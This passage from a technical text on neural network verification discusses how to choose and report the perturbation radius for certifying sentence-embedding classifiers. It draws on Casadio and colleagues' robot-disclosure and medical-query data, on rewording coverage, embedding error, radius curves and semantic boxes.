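Both comparisons help set a radius. Users change one word to reverse a sentence's meaning and many to rephrase it, so the unmatched comparison shows what a ball will contain in practice. The matched comparison shows whether the encoder's output reflects the change in meaning at all. Frias also found that the best cosine threshold differed by a median of 0.26 between pairs with high and low word overlap. A radius that suits typos may therefore be far too small for paraphrases, even with a good encoder.

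Several methods produce label-changing edits with controlled wording. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) inserts either a negation or a harmless addition at the same positions in a sentence, so that the two versions differ from the original by similar amounts of text. *Sentence Smith* (2025) converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph, generates a new sentence from it and checks the result with a model trained to recognise contradiction and entailment. Besides negation, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that attach a modifier to a different word or swap who does what to whom.

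A classifier that only detects medical queries should give the "withhold" and "administer" instructions the same label. The correct label changes only when an edit changes the topic, and such an edit may well move the embedding further than swapping these two verbs does.

If the encoder is the problem, further training may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning encoders on synthetic examples of negation and hedging produced large gains on negation tests, with comparable performance on general ones. But retraining the encoder changes every distance, so the neighbour checks and displacement measurements have to be repeated.

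### A comparison of two radii

In a 2025 study in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics*, Casadio and colleagues measured rewording coverage for cubes with ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.05. They used two data sets, one with more varied meanings than the other.

The R-U-A-Robot data set has 6,800 queries, which its creators drew from templates, crowd workers and existing sources. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and in another 680 it is unclear whether the user is asking this. Casadio and colleagues merged these two groups into a positive class of 3,400, because disclosing unnecessarily that the system is a machine does less harm than failing to disclose it. The positive queries are roughly the same question worded in many ways. The medical data set has 2,917 queries collected from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical and cover many different complaints.

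The team trained the small 30-input ReLU head on each data set without robustness training. Its test accuracy on the robot data, averaged over five runs, was 93.57%, about a percentage point lower than on the medical data. They then reworded the positive sentences by rule. For the medical data, they also used Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce altered versions of a sentence.

| Level | Changes | Example |
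|---|---|---|
| Character | Insert, delete, repeat or swap a letter, or replace it with one from a neighbouring key | "Are you a ronot?" |
| Word | Delete or repeat a word, or change the word order | "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?" |
| Word, robot data only | Add or remove a negation, or change the number or tense of a verb | "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" |
| Sentence, medical data only | Rewrite the sentence with Polyjuice | |

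The team says in the methods section that it did not negate medical queries because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the label unclear, but a footnote lists negation and verb changes among the medical rewordings. The team also says it applied each type of change four times per sentence. That fits the robot data, which has about 42 rewordings per query, but the medical data has only about 11.

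The results for the two radii were:

| | Robot, ε = 0.005 | Robot, ε = 0.05 | Medical, ε = 0.005 | Medical, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cubes | 3,400 | 3,400 | 989 | 989 |
| Volume of each cube | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Verified share (ERAN) | 88.67% | 0.00% | 97.86% | 5.00% |
| Rewordings in at least one cube | 2,821 of 144,500 | 55,592 of 144,500 | 10 of 11,209 | 3,194 of 11,209 |
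| Rewording coverage | 1.95% | 38.47% | 0.09% | 28.49% |

The printed volumes, 0.01³⁰ and 0.1³⁰, confirm that ε in the paper is half the side of a cube. If ε were the whole side, the larger cube's volume would be about 10⁻³⁹ instead of 10⁻³⁰.

The paper's text gives coverage at ε = 0.05 as "up to 48%", but the table lists 38.47%, which matches the sentence counts. The 48% may come from a different type of region, for which a later table lists 47.67%.

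Increasing the radius tenfold raised coverage from almost nothing to about a third, but the verified share fell sharply. Casadio and colleagues call this the trade-off between verifiability and generalisability. They conclude that researchers who reported only the verified share would favour ε = 0.005 and get results that are mathematically sound but useless in practice.

The larger radius was no better on the robot data. The coverage figures count all cubes, including those ERAN did not certify. At ε = 0.05, ERAN certified none of the robot cubes, so none of the 55,592 rewordings inside them has a guarantee. At ε = 0.005, certificates cover some of the rewordings, but at most 1.95%.

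On the medical data, the larger radius probably protects more rewordings. If the certified cubes contain a typical share of the covered rewordings, about 5% of 28.49%, or 1.4% of all rewordings, have a guarantee at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.005, the figure cannot exceed 0.09%. The assumption may be wrong, because cubes that are easy to certify may lie in unusual parts of the space. Counting the rewordings inside certified cubes would show which radius protects more, and researchers who have already run the verifier can do this with almost no extra work.

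Results at two radii also give little information about the values in between, and the verified share at 0.05 was higher with the complete verifier Marabou and after robust training. But the coverage figures don't depend on the verifier, and they show that the median distance from a rewording to the nearest cube centre was above 0.05 on both data sets.

For the robot data, this distance is surprisingly large given that the rewordings were only typos and changes to individual words. More than 60% of them still fell outside all 3,400 cubes. The comparison contains no full paraphrases of robot questions, such as "Am I speaking with a person?", so the 38.47% does not estimate how well the cubes cover the different ways people ask the question.

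### Did the rewordings keep their labels?

Covering a rewording is desirable only if it deserves the same label as the original sentence. In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with the chatbot Vicuna. They asked it to rephrase each sentence five times and checked the results in three ways.

For the first check, two people rated 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. The table shows their answers on whether the positive label was still correct, with the first rater's figure before the second's.

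| Rewordings | Label correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, typos and word changes | 88%, 85% | 1%, 5% | 11%, 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 78%, 70% | 20%, 24% | 2%, 6% |
| Medical, typos and word changes | 90%, 97.5% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88%, 74% | 4%, 0% | 8%, 26% |

The two raters judged, on average, that more than a fifth of the robot paraphrases had lost their label. To be robust on a ball that contained every paraphrase, a classifier would therefore have to mislabel many of them. The raters also often disagreed about which sentences had changed, and their agreement on labels was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such coefficients tend to be low when nearly all answers are the same, but Casadio and colleagues also point out that the robot label is ambiguous. Nobody rated the Polyjuice sentences, which are the paraphrases used to compare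 the two radii.

Some of Vicuna's failures are easy to recognise. It rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" and turned a question about a missed period into a request for help finding it. Others are subtler, such as changing "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?", which is still a medical query but presupposes a different illness.

The second check was a filter that kept only rewordings with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.6. With the Sentence-BERT encoder, it kept 67% of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions and 92% of its paraphrases of medical queries. Filtering takes much less work than human rating, but it uses the encoder to select the sentences that are supposed to test it. The filter rejects a correct paraphrase if the encoder places it far from the original, and removing such paraphrases from the test set would make coverage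 look better. Casadio and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing regions from the filtered rewordings but measuring coverage on the unfiltered ones.

The filter's results also show that embedding distance is only loosely related to difference in meaning. The filter rejected 12% of the robot questions with a single typo but less than 1% of those with a changed word, even though some of the word changes were negations. For unit vectors, a cosine similarity of 0.6 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.89, so a single typo can put a short question's embedding far from the original.

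The third check was ROUGE-N, which measures the overlap in sequences of N words. Its precision is the share of the rewording's sequences that also occur in the original, and its recall is the share of the original's sequences that occur in the rewording. For the filtered robot paraphrases with Sentence-BERT, precision fell from 0.57 for single words to 0.34 for pairs and 0.21 for triples, as expected when a paraphrase keeps some words and rearranges them.

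The unfiltered scores are hard to believe because they rise from 0.50 for single words to 0.56 for pairs. A pair can match only if both of its words match, so in ordinary sentences pairs should not score higher than single words. Casadio and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that long passages were copied, but confirming this would require recalculating the scores.

Even correct ROUGE scores don't show whether a label has changed, since a sentence with its meaning reversed can share nearly all its words with the original and a good paraphrase almost none. The scores are useful for describing how far a set of rewordings departs from the original wording, and for matching rewordings with label-changing edits by word overlap. Only the human check can establish whether a sentence is a rewording or a label-changing edit.

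### Embedding error

Coverage rises with ε whether or not the added sentences belong in the balls, so we also need a measure that gets worse as wrong sentences enter. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the percentage of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence of another class. The embedding error for the three medical balls in the six-sentence example is zero at ε = 0.07. At ε = 0.20, the ball around M3 contains O3, so the error is one in three.

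The team measured embedding error on semantic boxes, which are drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, and did not publish a value for the ε-cubes. The test sentences were 40,270 rewordings of non-robot queries and 12,709 rewordings of non-medical ones. On the robot data, five of the seven combinations of encoder and head had an embedding error above zero, with a maximum of 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes. On the medical data, the error was always zero. The team concludes that the problem exists but does not seem severe.

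These figures probably understate the error rate, for two reasons. First, they appear to count errors only in certified boxes but divide by all 3,400 boxes. Coverage in the same table changes with the head even when the boxes stay the same, which can happen only if uncertified boxes are left out. In the worst case, the verifier certified 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744, and 3 errors in 744 boxes is a rate of 0.4%.

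The second reason is that certification removes most of the errors, because the only wrong-class sentences left in certified regions are those that the head mislabels. The embedding error can therefore be low among certified regions even when many of the original regions would require the classifier to mislabel a sentence. Judging a radius requires computing the embedding error over all regions before running the verifier.

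The number of affected regions also does not show how many sentences are affected. In the worst case, the three boxes contained 101 rewordings of non-robot questions. One was "You a chump", shortened from "Are you a chump?", which is worded much like "Are you a robot?" but does not ask whether the listener is a robot. Other cases may be labelling errors. The data set labels the scrambled query "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, although randomly reordering the words of a positive query could produce almost the same string.

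Only about 12.5% of the word changes to non-robot queries passed the cosine filter under each of the three encoders, compared with more than 98% for word changes in every other group. Something may have gone wrong when the team generated these sentences or paired them with their originals. They make up 17,309 of the 40,270 test sentences, so the robot figures deserve some caution.

The acceptable embedding error depends on what the positive label triggers. If it makes a chatbot disclose that it is a machine, a wrong sentence in the ball causes an unnecessary disclosure. If the certified label means a message is safe to pass on, a wrong sentence in the ball is a dangerous message that the classifier is guaranteed to label safe.

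### How far a coverage figure can be trusted

A coverage figure applies only to the rewordings generated for the test, and a different mix can change it substantially. Suppose a radius covers 60% of typos and 10% of paraphrases. Coverage is 55% on a test set with nine typos for every paraphrase, but 15% if that ratio is reversed. Reporting coverage separately for each kind of rewording avoids this problem and lets a reader who knows how a service's users write calculate a weighted average for that service.

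A coverage estimate can be less precise than the number of rewordings suggests. The 11,209 medical rewordings come from 989 queries, and rewordings of the same query tend to give similar results, so the margin of error depends more on the number of queries than on the number of rewordings. Using the same data to choose ε and to report its coverage also makes the reported figure slightly too favourable. Setting aside some originals, with all their rewordings, for measuring coverage prevents this.

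It is also useful to test the regions on real texts that were not used to build them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew one large box around the internal representations of 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others. The box contained 83% of the new texts for a classifier based on GPT-2 but only 23% for one based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 texts, these shares are uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap between the models is far larger.

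Kezins and colleagues use boxes because they think ε-balls have no semantic meaning for text. Displacement measurements can test that objection for a particular encoder and task. If most rewordings move the embedding less than 0.07 and almost all label-changing edits move it more, a ball of radius 0.07 has a usable meaning. If the two sets are thoroughly mixed, the objection is correct.

Random rewordings are also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try many versions and keep the one that works. The typos in Casadio and colleagues' study were mild, as they never altered the first or last letter of a word or any word shorter than three letters. If 95% of random typos stay inside the ball, an attacker who tries 50 independent typos has a 92% chance of finding at least one outside it. The classifier may still label the sentence with that typo correctly, but the certificate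 doesn't guarantee it.

A stricter measure is the share of original sentences whose rewordings all fall inside the ball. If each sentence had 20 rewordings, each with an independent 95% chance of falling inside, this share would be about 36%. The measure still covers only the listed rewordings, and an attacker may use others.

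## Running the verifier over a range of radii and reporting the result

Distances between texts can narrow ε to a range before anyone trains a classifier head. Running the verifier at several radii in and around that range gives a radius curve, which is the verified share plotted against ε. A single point on the curve can mislead, even in an example with only six sentences. The table compares the linear head used so far, whose score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, with the alternative head, whose score is x₂ − 0.5. Both heads label all six sentences correctly.

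| Sentence | Maximal safe radius, x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Maximal safe radius, x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| M2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| M3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| O1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| O2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| O3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A ball passes as long as ε is below the maximal safe radius of its centre. At ε = 0.05, both heads pass on all six balls. At 0.07, the first head passes on five and the second on six. At 0.085, the first passes on five and the second on four, and at 0.10 both pass on four. Anyone who picks the radius after seeing these results can present either head as the more robust one. The mean maximal safe radius doesn't distinguish the heads either, since it is 0.19 for both, although the smallest is 0.06 for the first head and 0.08 for the second.

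In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of reversal between two networks that classify handwritten digits. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in the literature, the first network passed on 100% of the images and the second on 93%. At 0.04, the first passed on 49% and the second on 66%.

The team computed such curves for 12 digit networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. Within each network, the curves for training and test images did not differ significantly, but samples of this size can reveal only fairly large differences. Sentence embeddings may also behave differently. The rank correlation of the images' radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image that was fragile for one network was often much less fragile for another.

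The curve's starting point also matters. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines certified accuracy at ε as the probability that a classifier is both correct and robust at that radius, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and cannot rise as ε grows. Bosman and colleagues instead leave out the images that a network misclassifies, so all their curves start at 100%, even for a network with a test accuracy of only 75.7%.

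### Bounding the maximal safe radius from both sides

The exact formula for the maximal safe radius works only for a linear head. For a ReLU network the exact value can take too long to compute, because the time that complete verification needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, two kinds of tool bound the radius from opposite sides:

- A verifier gives a lower bound. If it proves the property at 0.04, the maximal safe radius is at least 0.04.
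- An attack, meaning a search for a point with a wrong label, gives an upper bound. If it finds such a point at a distance of 0.12, the maximal safe radius is at most 0.12.

Finding either bound does not require trying every radius, because a proof at one radius also covers all smaller ones, and a counterexample at one radius also lies in all larger balls. A binary search can therefore start in the middle of the range and discard half of it after each answer. Bosman and colleagues searched 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399, for which eight answers should be enough. When run one query at a time, the search took 12.7 queries on average, because some ran out of time or memory and did not show which half to discard.

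The medical query M3 shows how far apart the bounds can be. On the three-unit version of the linear head, interval propagation proves the property up to 0.045. An attack that tries the corners of the cube finds a wrong label just beyond the true limit of 0.09. An attack restricted to collected sentences finds nothing closer than the non-medical query O4, at 0.12. The gap between 0.045 and 0.12 therefore comes from both the looseness of the verifier and the shortage of collected sentences near M3. The head correctly labels O4 non-medical, so O4 is not a classification error.

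In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) made an early application of this two-sided approach to text. They trained more than 20 convolutional and recurrent networks to classify film reviews and news, then measured how far the vector of a single word could move before the label changed. They computed the lower bound by enclosing each layer's activation functions between straight lines and carrying the resulting bounds through the network. They computed the upper bound with a tree search over the nearest replacement words, up to 10,000 per word, keeping only those with a suitable part of speech.

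The table shows some of the averages over 100 texts per data set. The distances are Euclidean and given as a fraction of the diameter of the embedding space, the largest possible distance between two points in it.

| Data set and word vectors | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words for which the search found a label-changing replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews), Keras | 0.055 | 0.986 | 6.0% |
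| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 22.4% |
| SST (film-review sentences), GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 81.1% |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 0.679 | 96.5% |

The upper bounds are between 18 and several hundred times the lower bounds. Part of this gap comes from how the averages were computed. La Malfa and colleagues set the upper bound to the full diameter whenever the search found no replacement, as happened for about 94% of the words in the IMDB reviews. The IMDB average implies that the replacements the search did find lay at about 0.77 of the diameter, which is still 14 times the lower bound.

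The rest of the gap may exist because the lower bound is loose, or because the nearest point with another label is not a word, so a search through words cannot find it. The upper bounds are also based on any change of label, whether or not it is an error. In one positive film review, replacing "many" with "worst" made the network predict a negative review, which may well be correct for the edited text.

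Some of the lower bounds were useful on their own. For certain words in networks with small embeddings, the lower bound exceeded the diameter of the embedding space, so no replacement for that word could change the label. The average lower bound on SST fell from 0.278 with 5-dimensional word vectors to 0.002 with 100-dimensional ones.

### Recent radius measurements for text

Recent text studies report parts of a radius curve. Zhang and colleagues tested attention heads in GPT-2, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. They checked whether a head kept attending most to the same word when every coordinate of every token's vector could move by up to ε. Two heads that earlier research had assigned the same function turned out to be very different:

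| ε | First attention head certified | Second attention head certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | Fails | Fails |

A study limited to ε = 0.002 would have found no difference between them. (The property concerns the model's internal workings, so these figures are not verified shares of a text classifier.)

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) relates its radii to word changes by measuring the maximum-norm distance between the vectors of words and those of their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. The smallest radius in its experiments, 0.0001, is well below the average distance for a dropped letter. A radius of 0.001 reaches the closest synonyms, and 0.005 overlaps with the range of synonym distances on a data set of toxic comments. Marking such distances on the horizontal axis of a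 radius curve would show readers which kinds of edit the verified share at each radius might cover.

*Label Forensics* (2025) estimates a radius for each sentence by sampling. It adds random noise to the sentence's embedding, decodes the result into text and runs the classifier on that text. If enough of the decoded texts keep the original label, for example 70%, it increases the noise. Because the method tests actual sentences, it avoids counterexamples that correspond to no text. However, the resulting radius is not a lower bound on the maximal safe radius, since a 70% threshold allows up to 30% of the sampled texts to change label.

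### Why a verified share is low

A verifier can fail to prove robustness on a ball because the ball contains a counterexample, the verifier's bounds are too loose, or it ran out of time. It helps to count these outcomes separately, as interval propagation on the three-unit head shows. The counterexamples in the table come from an attack that tries the corners of each cube.

| ε | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown | Balls on which the property holds |
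|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.07 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The verified share is 67% at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10. At 0.05 the property holds on the two unproved balls but the verifier fails to prove it, while at 0.10 the head violates the property on the two unproved balls. Between 0.10 and 0.16 the verified share falls to zero, although the property still holds on the same four balls. The results also bound the share of balls on which the property holds. At 0.07 this share is at least 4 of 6, because the verifier proved four balls, and at most 5 of 6, because one ball has a counterexample. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats robust accuracy as an interval of this kind and tries to narrow it by improving the verification of individual inputs.

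Loose bounds can account for most of the failures. At ε = 0.05, Marabou certified 37.96% of Casadio and colleagues' medical cubes for an ordinary head, while ERAN certified 5.00%, so the property held on at least 32.96% of the cubes even though ERAN could not prove it. The published figures do not show whether the remaining 62% contain counterexamples or whether Marabou ran out of time on some of them.

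A loose verifier can also rank heads in the wrong order. Casadio and colleagues trained another head adversarially. At each step, they searched a region around each sentence, derived from the Polyjuice rewordings, for points that the head got wrong, and trained on those points. At ε = 0.05, ERAN certified 2.83% of the medical cubes for this head and 5.00% for the ordinary head. Marabou reversed the order, certifying 57.45% for the adversarially trained head and 37.96% for the ordinary one.

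Comparing two complete verifiers can show the effect of a time limit. On regions built around the Polyjuice rewordings, Marabou certified 82.24% for the adversarially trained head and αβ-CROWN certified 88.41%. If both tools are sound, the property holds on every region that either one certifies, so Marabou must have stopped without an answer on at least 6% of the regions, whether because of time, memory or numerical trouble.

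Robust training can make these failures more common. For one digit classifier, Bosman and colleagues found failed queries between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample on 5% of the test images. After adversarial training, the figure rose to between 31% and 35%. On larger networks for photographs, the verifier gave no answer at any radius for up to 62% of the images, even with an hour per query. The hardest queries tend to lie near the maximal safe radius, so the curve is often least certain where it falls most steeply.

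Certificates based on random sampling have a similar problem. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies how many tokens an attacker can change in a harmful prompt without preventing its detection. For the same detector and prompts, using 10,000 random samples per prompt instead of a million lowered the average certified radius, because fewer samples give a more cautious estimate of the detection rate.

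The following steps separate the causes for an ordinary verification run:

1. Record the tool's own answer for each ball, including whether it stopped because of a time or memory limit.
2. Run an attack on every unproved ball, and run the network on any point it finds to confirm the wrong label.
3. Rerun the remaining balls with a complete verifier and a longer time limit. More time alone does not help an incomplete verifier that has already finished with bounds that are too loose.
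4. Report the balls that are still undecided as unknown.

It also helps to test the verifier on problems with a known answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks and inputs whose robustness is proved mathematically, with adjustable difficulty. If a verifier returns "unknown" on one of these, it has failed to prove a property that holds. A counterexample would indicate a bug or a rounding problem.

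A linear head avoids both loose bounds and time limits. Its lowest score over a box can be computed exactly by taking the end of each coordinate's range that gives the lower score. Kezins and colleagues verified linear heads for detecting toxic text, and every box configuration they tried contained points that the classifier would label as harmless. These points are definite counterexamples, but the team could not turn any of them back into a prompt, so they do not show that a toxic text can get past the classifier.

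### Testing whether the radius is too easy

The simplest way to find out whether nearly every accurate head passes at a given radius is to verify several heads trained in different ways. The table shows the results for Casadio and colleagues' ordinary heads and for heads trained adversarially on cubes of the same size as those verified.

| Data and head | ε = 0.005, ERAN | ε = 0.05, ERAN | ε = 0.05, Marabou |
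|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 88.67% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot, adversarial | 98.22% | 0.12% | 18.46% |
| Medical, ordinary | 97.86% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical, adversarial | 99.60% | 8.68% | 62.57% |

On the medical data, ε = 0.005 is too easy a test. Casadio and colleagues tested seven heads at this radius, and all had verified shares between 97.47% and 99.60%. A stronger verifier could not reveal large differences between the heads, because it could only move these shares closer to 100%.

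At the larger radius, 0.05, verification with Marabou clearly separates the medical heads. Among six heads with test accuracies between 93% and 95%, the verified share ranged from 1.14% to 62.57%. The head with the lowest share was trained on extra sentences with typos, which might have been expected to make it more robust. With ERAN, the verified share was below 9% for all six heads, so comparing the heads requires a strong verifier as well as a suitable radius.

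On the robot data, the two heads' verification results differ at both radii. Adversarial training at 0.05 raised the share Marabou verified from 1.79% to 18.46% and lowered test accuracy from 93.57% to 92.24%.

A difference between two heads can also be due to chance, because training starts from random weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is about this problem. Casadio and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs for accuracy but not for the verified share, so it is hard to judge whether a gap of one or two percentage points is due to chance. Training each head from several random seeds and reporting the range of verified shares would show how much they vary between runs.

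A control with shuffled labels could show whether a radius tests anything the head has learned about the classes, though this is a proposal, not an established test. A second head of the same design would be trained until it fits the training sentences with shuffled labels. The verifier would then check whether this head predicts each sentence's shuffled label throughout the ball around that sentence. If this head passes nearly as often as one trained and verified on the true labels, the radius mainly tests whether a network can separate individual points.

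The six sentences illustrate this without any training. There are 20 ways to label three of them "medical". At ε = 0.01 no balls overlap, so for each labelling some classifier passes on all six balls. At 0.05 the balls of M1 and M2 overlap, as do those of O1 and O2. A classifier can then pass on all six balls only if the sentences in each pair share a label, which is true of 4 of the 20 labellings. So at 0.05, but not at 0.01, a perfect result requires similar sentences to have the same label.

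The control is informative mainly when the shuffled head passes. A head that has memorised random labels may have boundaries very close to the sentences and fail at almost any radius, which would not show that the radius is a useful one. Two precautions are also necessary:

- The head has to fit the shuffled labels, and the balls must include both classes. A head that has learned nothing may give every input the same label and pass on half the balls at any radius. A head with about 4,200 parameters may be too small to memorise thousands of labels, in which case both heads in the comparison should be larger.
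- An attack should check the unproved balls. Memorising random labels may make a network harder to verify, so an "unknown" must not count as a failure of the head.

### Choosing a radius for the six sentences

We can now compare the measurements for the six-sentence example. The verified balls are those of the original head, whose score is x₁ + x₂ − 1.

| ε | Balls verified | Non-empty balls | Balls with a sentence of the other class | Rewordings covered |
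|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.07 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.16 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

The smallest radius, 0.01, is easy to rule out because all the balls are empty, and so is the largest, 0.16, because the balls around M3 and O3 contain each other's centres.

The choice between 0.05 and 0.07 depends on what the certificate needs to guarantee. At 0.05, it guarantees that, for each of the six sentences, the head assigns the required label to any text whose embedding lies within 0.05 of the sentence's. This covers six of the ten rewordings.

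At a radius of 0.07, the claim covers a larger ball around each sentence but holds for only five sentences. Eight rewordings lie within 0.07 of their originals, but O3's ball contains a point that the head labels as medical, so lying within 0.07 of O3 guarantees nothing. If none of the eight are rewordings of O3, all eight have a guarantee. If two are, only six do, the same number as at 0.05. If more than two are, fewer have a guarantee than at 0.05.

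A different head, with the score x₂ − 0.5, could combine the advantages of both. It passes on all six balls at radius 0.07, so all eight rewordings would have a guarantee. But adding O4 lowers the limit for a common radius to 0.06, so 0.07 would then be too large.

The better choice here is therefore 0.05, which is below this limit. With O4 included, both heads label all seven sentences correctly but fail on O4's ball at 0.05, because O4's maximal safe radius is 0.01 for the first head and 0.04 for the second. Lowering ε to 0.01 or less would hide this failure, and the balls would contain none of the rewordings. Some classifier can pass on all seven balls at 0.05, so the failure is a reason to retrain the head.

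### What to report

A reported share means more when ε is chosen before the verifier is run. If someone runs the verifier first and then picks the largest radius with a share above 95%, almost any head will appear robust. It is better to choose ε from neighbour distances and rewordings on one part of the data, write it down, and then verify balls around held-out sentences. The report can still include the full radius curve, with the chosen ε marked.

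Summary figures should include a low percentile of the certified radii, such as the 5th or 10th. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares methods by their average and maximum certified radius over the test texts, but a few texts with very large radii can raise both figures even if many others have no useful certificate.

The list below gives the information a reader needs to judge a published radius. Its entries are for the original linear head and the first six sentences at ε = 0.05.

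| Item to report | Entry for the six-sentence example |
|---|---|
| Encoder, its version and the number of dimensions | Invented embeddings, 2 dimensions |
| Norm, and any scaling or rotation before the head | Maximum norm, none |
| ε relative to the median nearest-neighbour distance | 0.05 / 0.06, or 0.83 |
| Share of non-empty balls | 2 of 6 |
| Class overlap: smallest opposite-class distance, and balls that contain a sentence of another class | 0.16 (0.12 with O4), none |
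| Rewording coverage, by kind of rewording, and the share inside certified balls | 6 of 10 (kinds not recorded), 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy on each class | 3 of 3 medical, 3 of 3 other |
| Verifier, time limit and outcomes | Exact formula, no limit: 6 proved, 0 counterexamples, 0 unknown |
| Whether ε was fixed before the run, and on which data | No: the same six sentences served for choosing ε and for verification |

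## What to verify when no single radius works

For some sentences, every radius fails one of the checks. Any ball around the medical query M3 that covers its rewording at (0.75, 0.70) also contains the non-medical query O4 at (0.52, 0.46). A region that extends further towards the rewording than towards O4 could cover the rewording and exclude O4.

Using one radius for every coordinate gives looser bounds as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the rewordings of a sentence move its embedding by up to 0.15 in three of 30 coordinates and by up to 0.02 in the other 27. A cube that covers them needs ε = 0.15 in all 30. For a linear head whose weights are all 1, the score can fall by 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 within the cube. In a box fitted to each coordinate's range, it can fall by only 3 × 0.15 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.99.

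### Building a semantic box

Casadio and colleagues build a semantic box around a sentence and its rewordings as follows:

1. Reword the sentence and embed all the versions.
2. Rotate the coordinates so that the axes follow the main directions in which the embeddings vary.
3. On each new axis, take the smallest and the largest coordinate as the bounds of the box.

The rotation comes from singular value decomposition. Put the embeddings in a matrix X, one per row, and subtract the average row. The decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. Multiplying an embedding by V gives its coordinates on the new axes. (The formula in the paper does not subtract the average. Without that step, the first direction mostly points from the origin towards the group of embeddings, whichever way they spread.)

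For example, two of M3's rewordings are at (0.66, 0.65) and (0.75, 0.70). The main direction is (0.78, 0.62), and the other is (−0.62, 0.78).

| Sentence | Embedding | Along the main direction | Along the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | (0.60, 0.58) | 0.831 | 0.081 |
| Rewording | (0.66, 0.65) | 0.921 | 0.098 |
| Rewording | (0.75, 0.70) | 1.023 | 0.082 |
| O4, for comparison | (0.52, 0.46) | 0.693 | 0.037 |

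The box runs from 0.831 to 1.023 on one axis and from 0.081 to 0.098 on the other, so O4 lies outside it. Its area is about 0.003, compared with 0.018 for the box without the rotation and 0.09 for the cube with ε = 0.15.

The verifier can handle the rotated box without a new method, because multiplying the head's first-layer weights by V keeps its outputs the same. The linear head's weights of 1 and 1 become 1.405 and 0.161. Its lowest score in the box is 1.405 × 0.831 + 0.161 × 0.081 − 1 = 0.18, so the proof succeeds.

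However, M3 now sits at a corner of its own box, so a typo that moves it by 0.01 towards O4 puts it outside, although a ball with ε = 0.05 would cover that typo. Adding a small margin to every side fixes this, but the margin is itself a radius that someone has to choose.

A box fitted this closely also becomes flat when there are few rewordings. Seven points can vary in at most six directions, so a box rotated to fit one sentence and six rewordings has no width in the other 24 of 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues' boxes around that many points have an average volume near 10⁻³⁰, not zero, so the researchers apparently used one rotation for the whole data set. This makes each box looser but leaves room for new sentences.

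The tightest convex region around the points is their convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of them. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because the computation needed to find its faces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Clustering and shrinking

A box can contain a sentence of another class even if none of the rewordings is close to that sentence. Suppose M3 has two further rewordings, at (0.50, 0.62) and (0.68, 0.44), and the linear head labels both as medical. The unrotated box around M3, these two and (0.75, 0.70) runs from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.44 to 0.70. O4 is inside this box, near a corner with no rewordings.

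Casadio and colleagues remove such wrong-class sentences by shrinking the box. For each one, their algorithm compares one possible cut per axis. Each cut would move the nearer bound on that axis just past the sentence. The algorithm makes the cut that loses the fewest sentences of the right class. Here, raising the lower bound of the first coordinate to just above 0.52 excludes O4 and loses one rewording.

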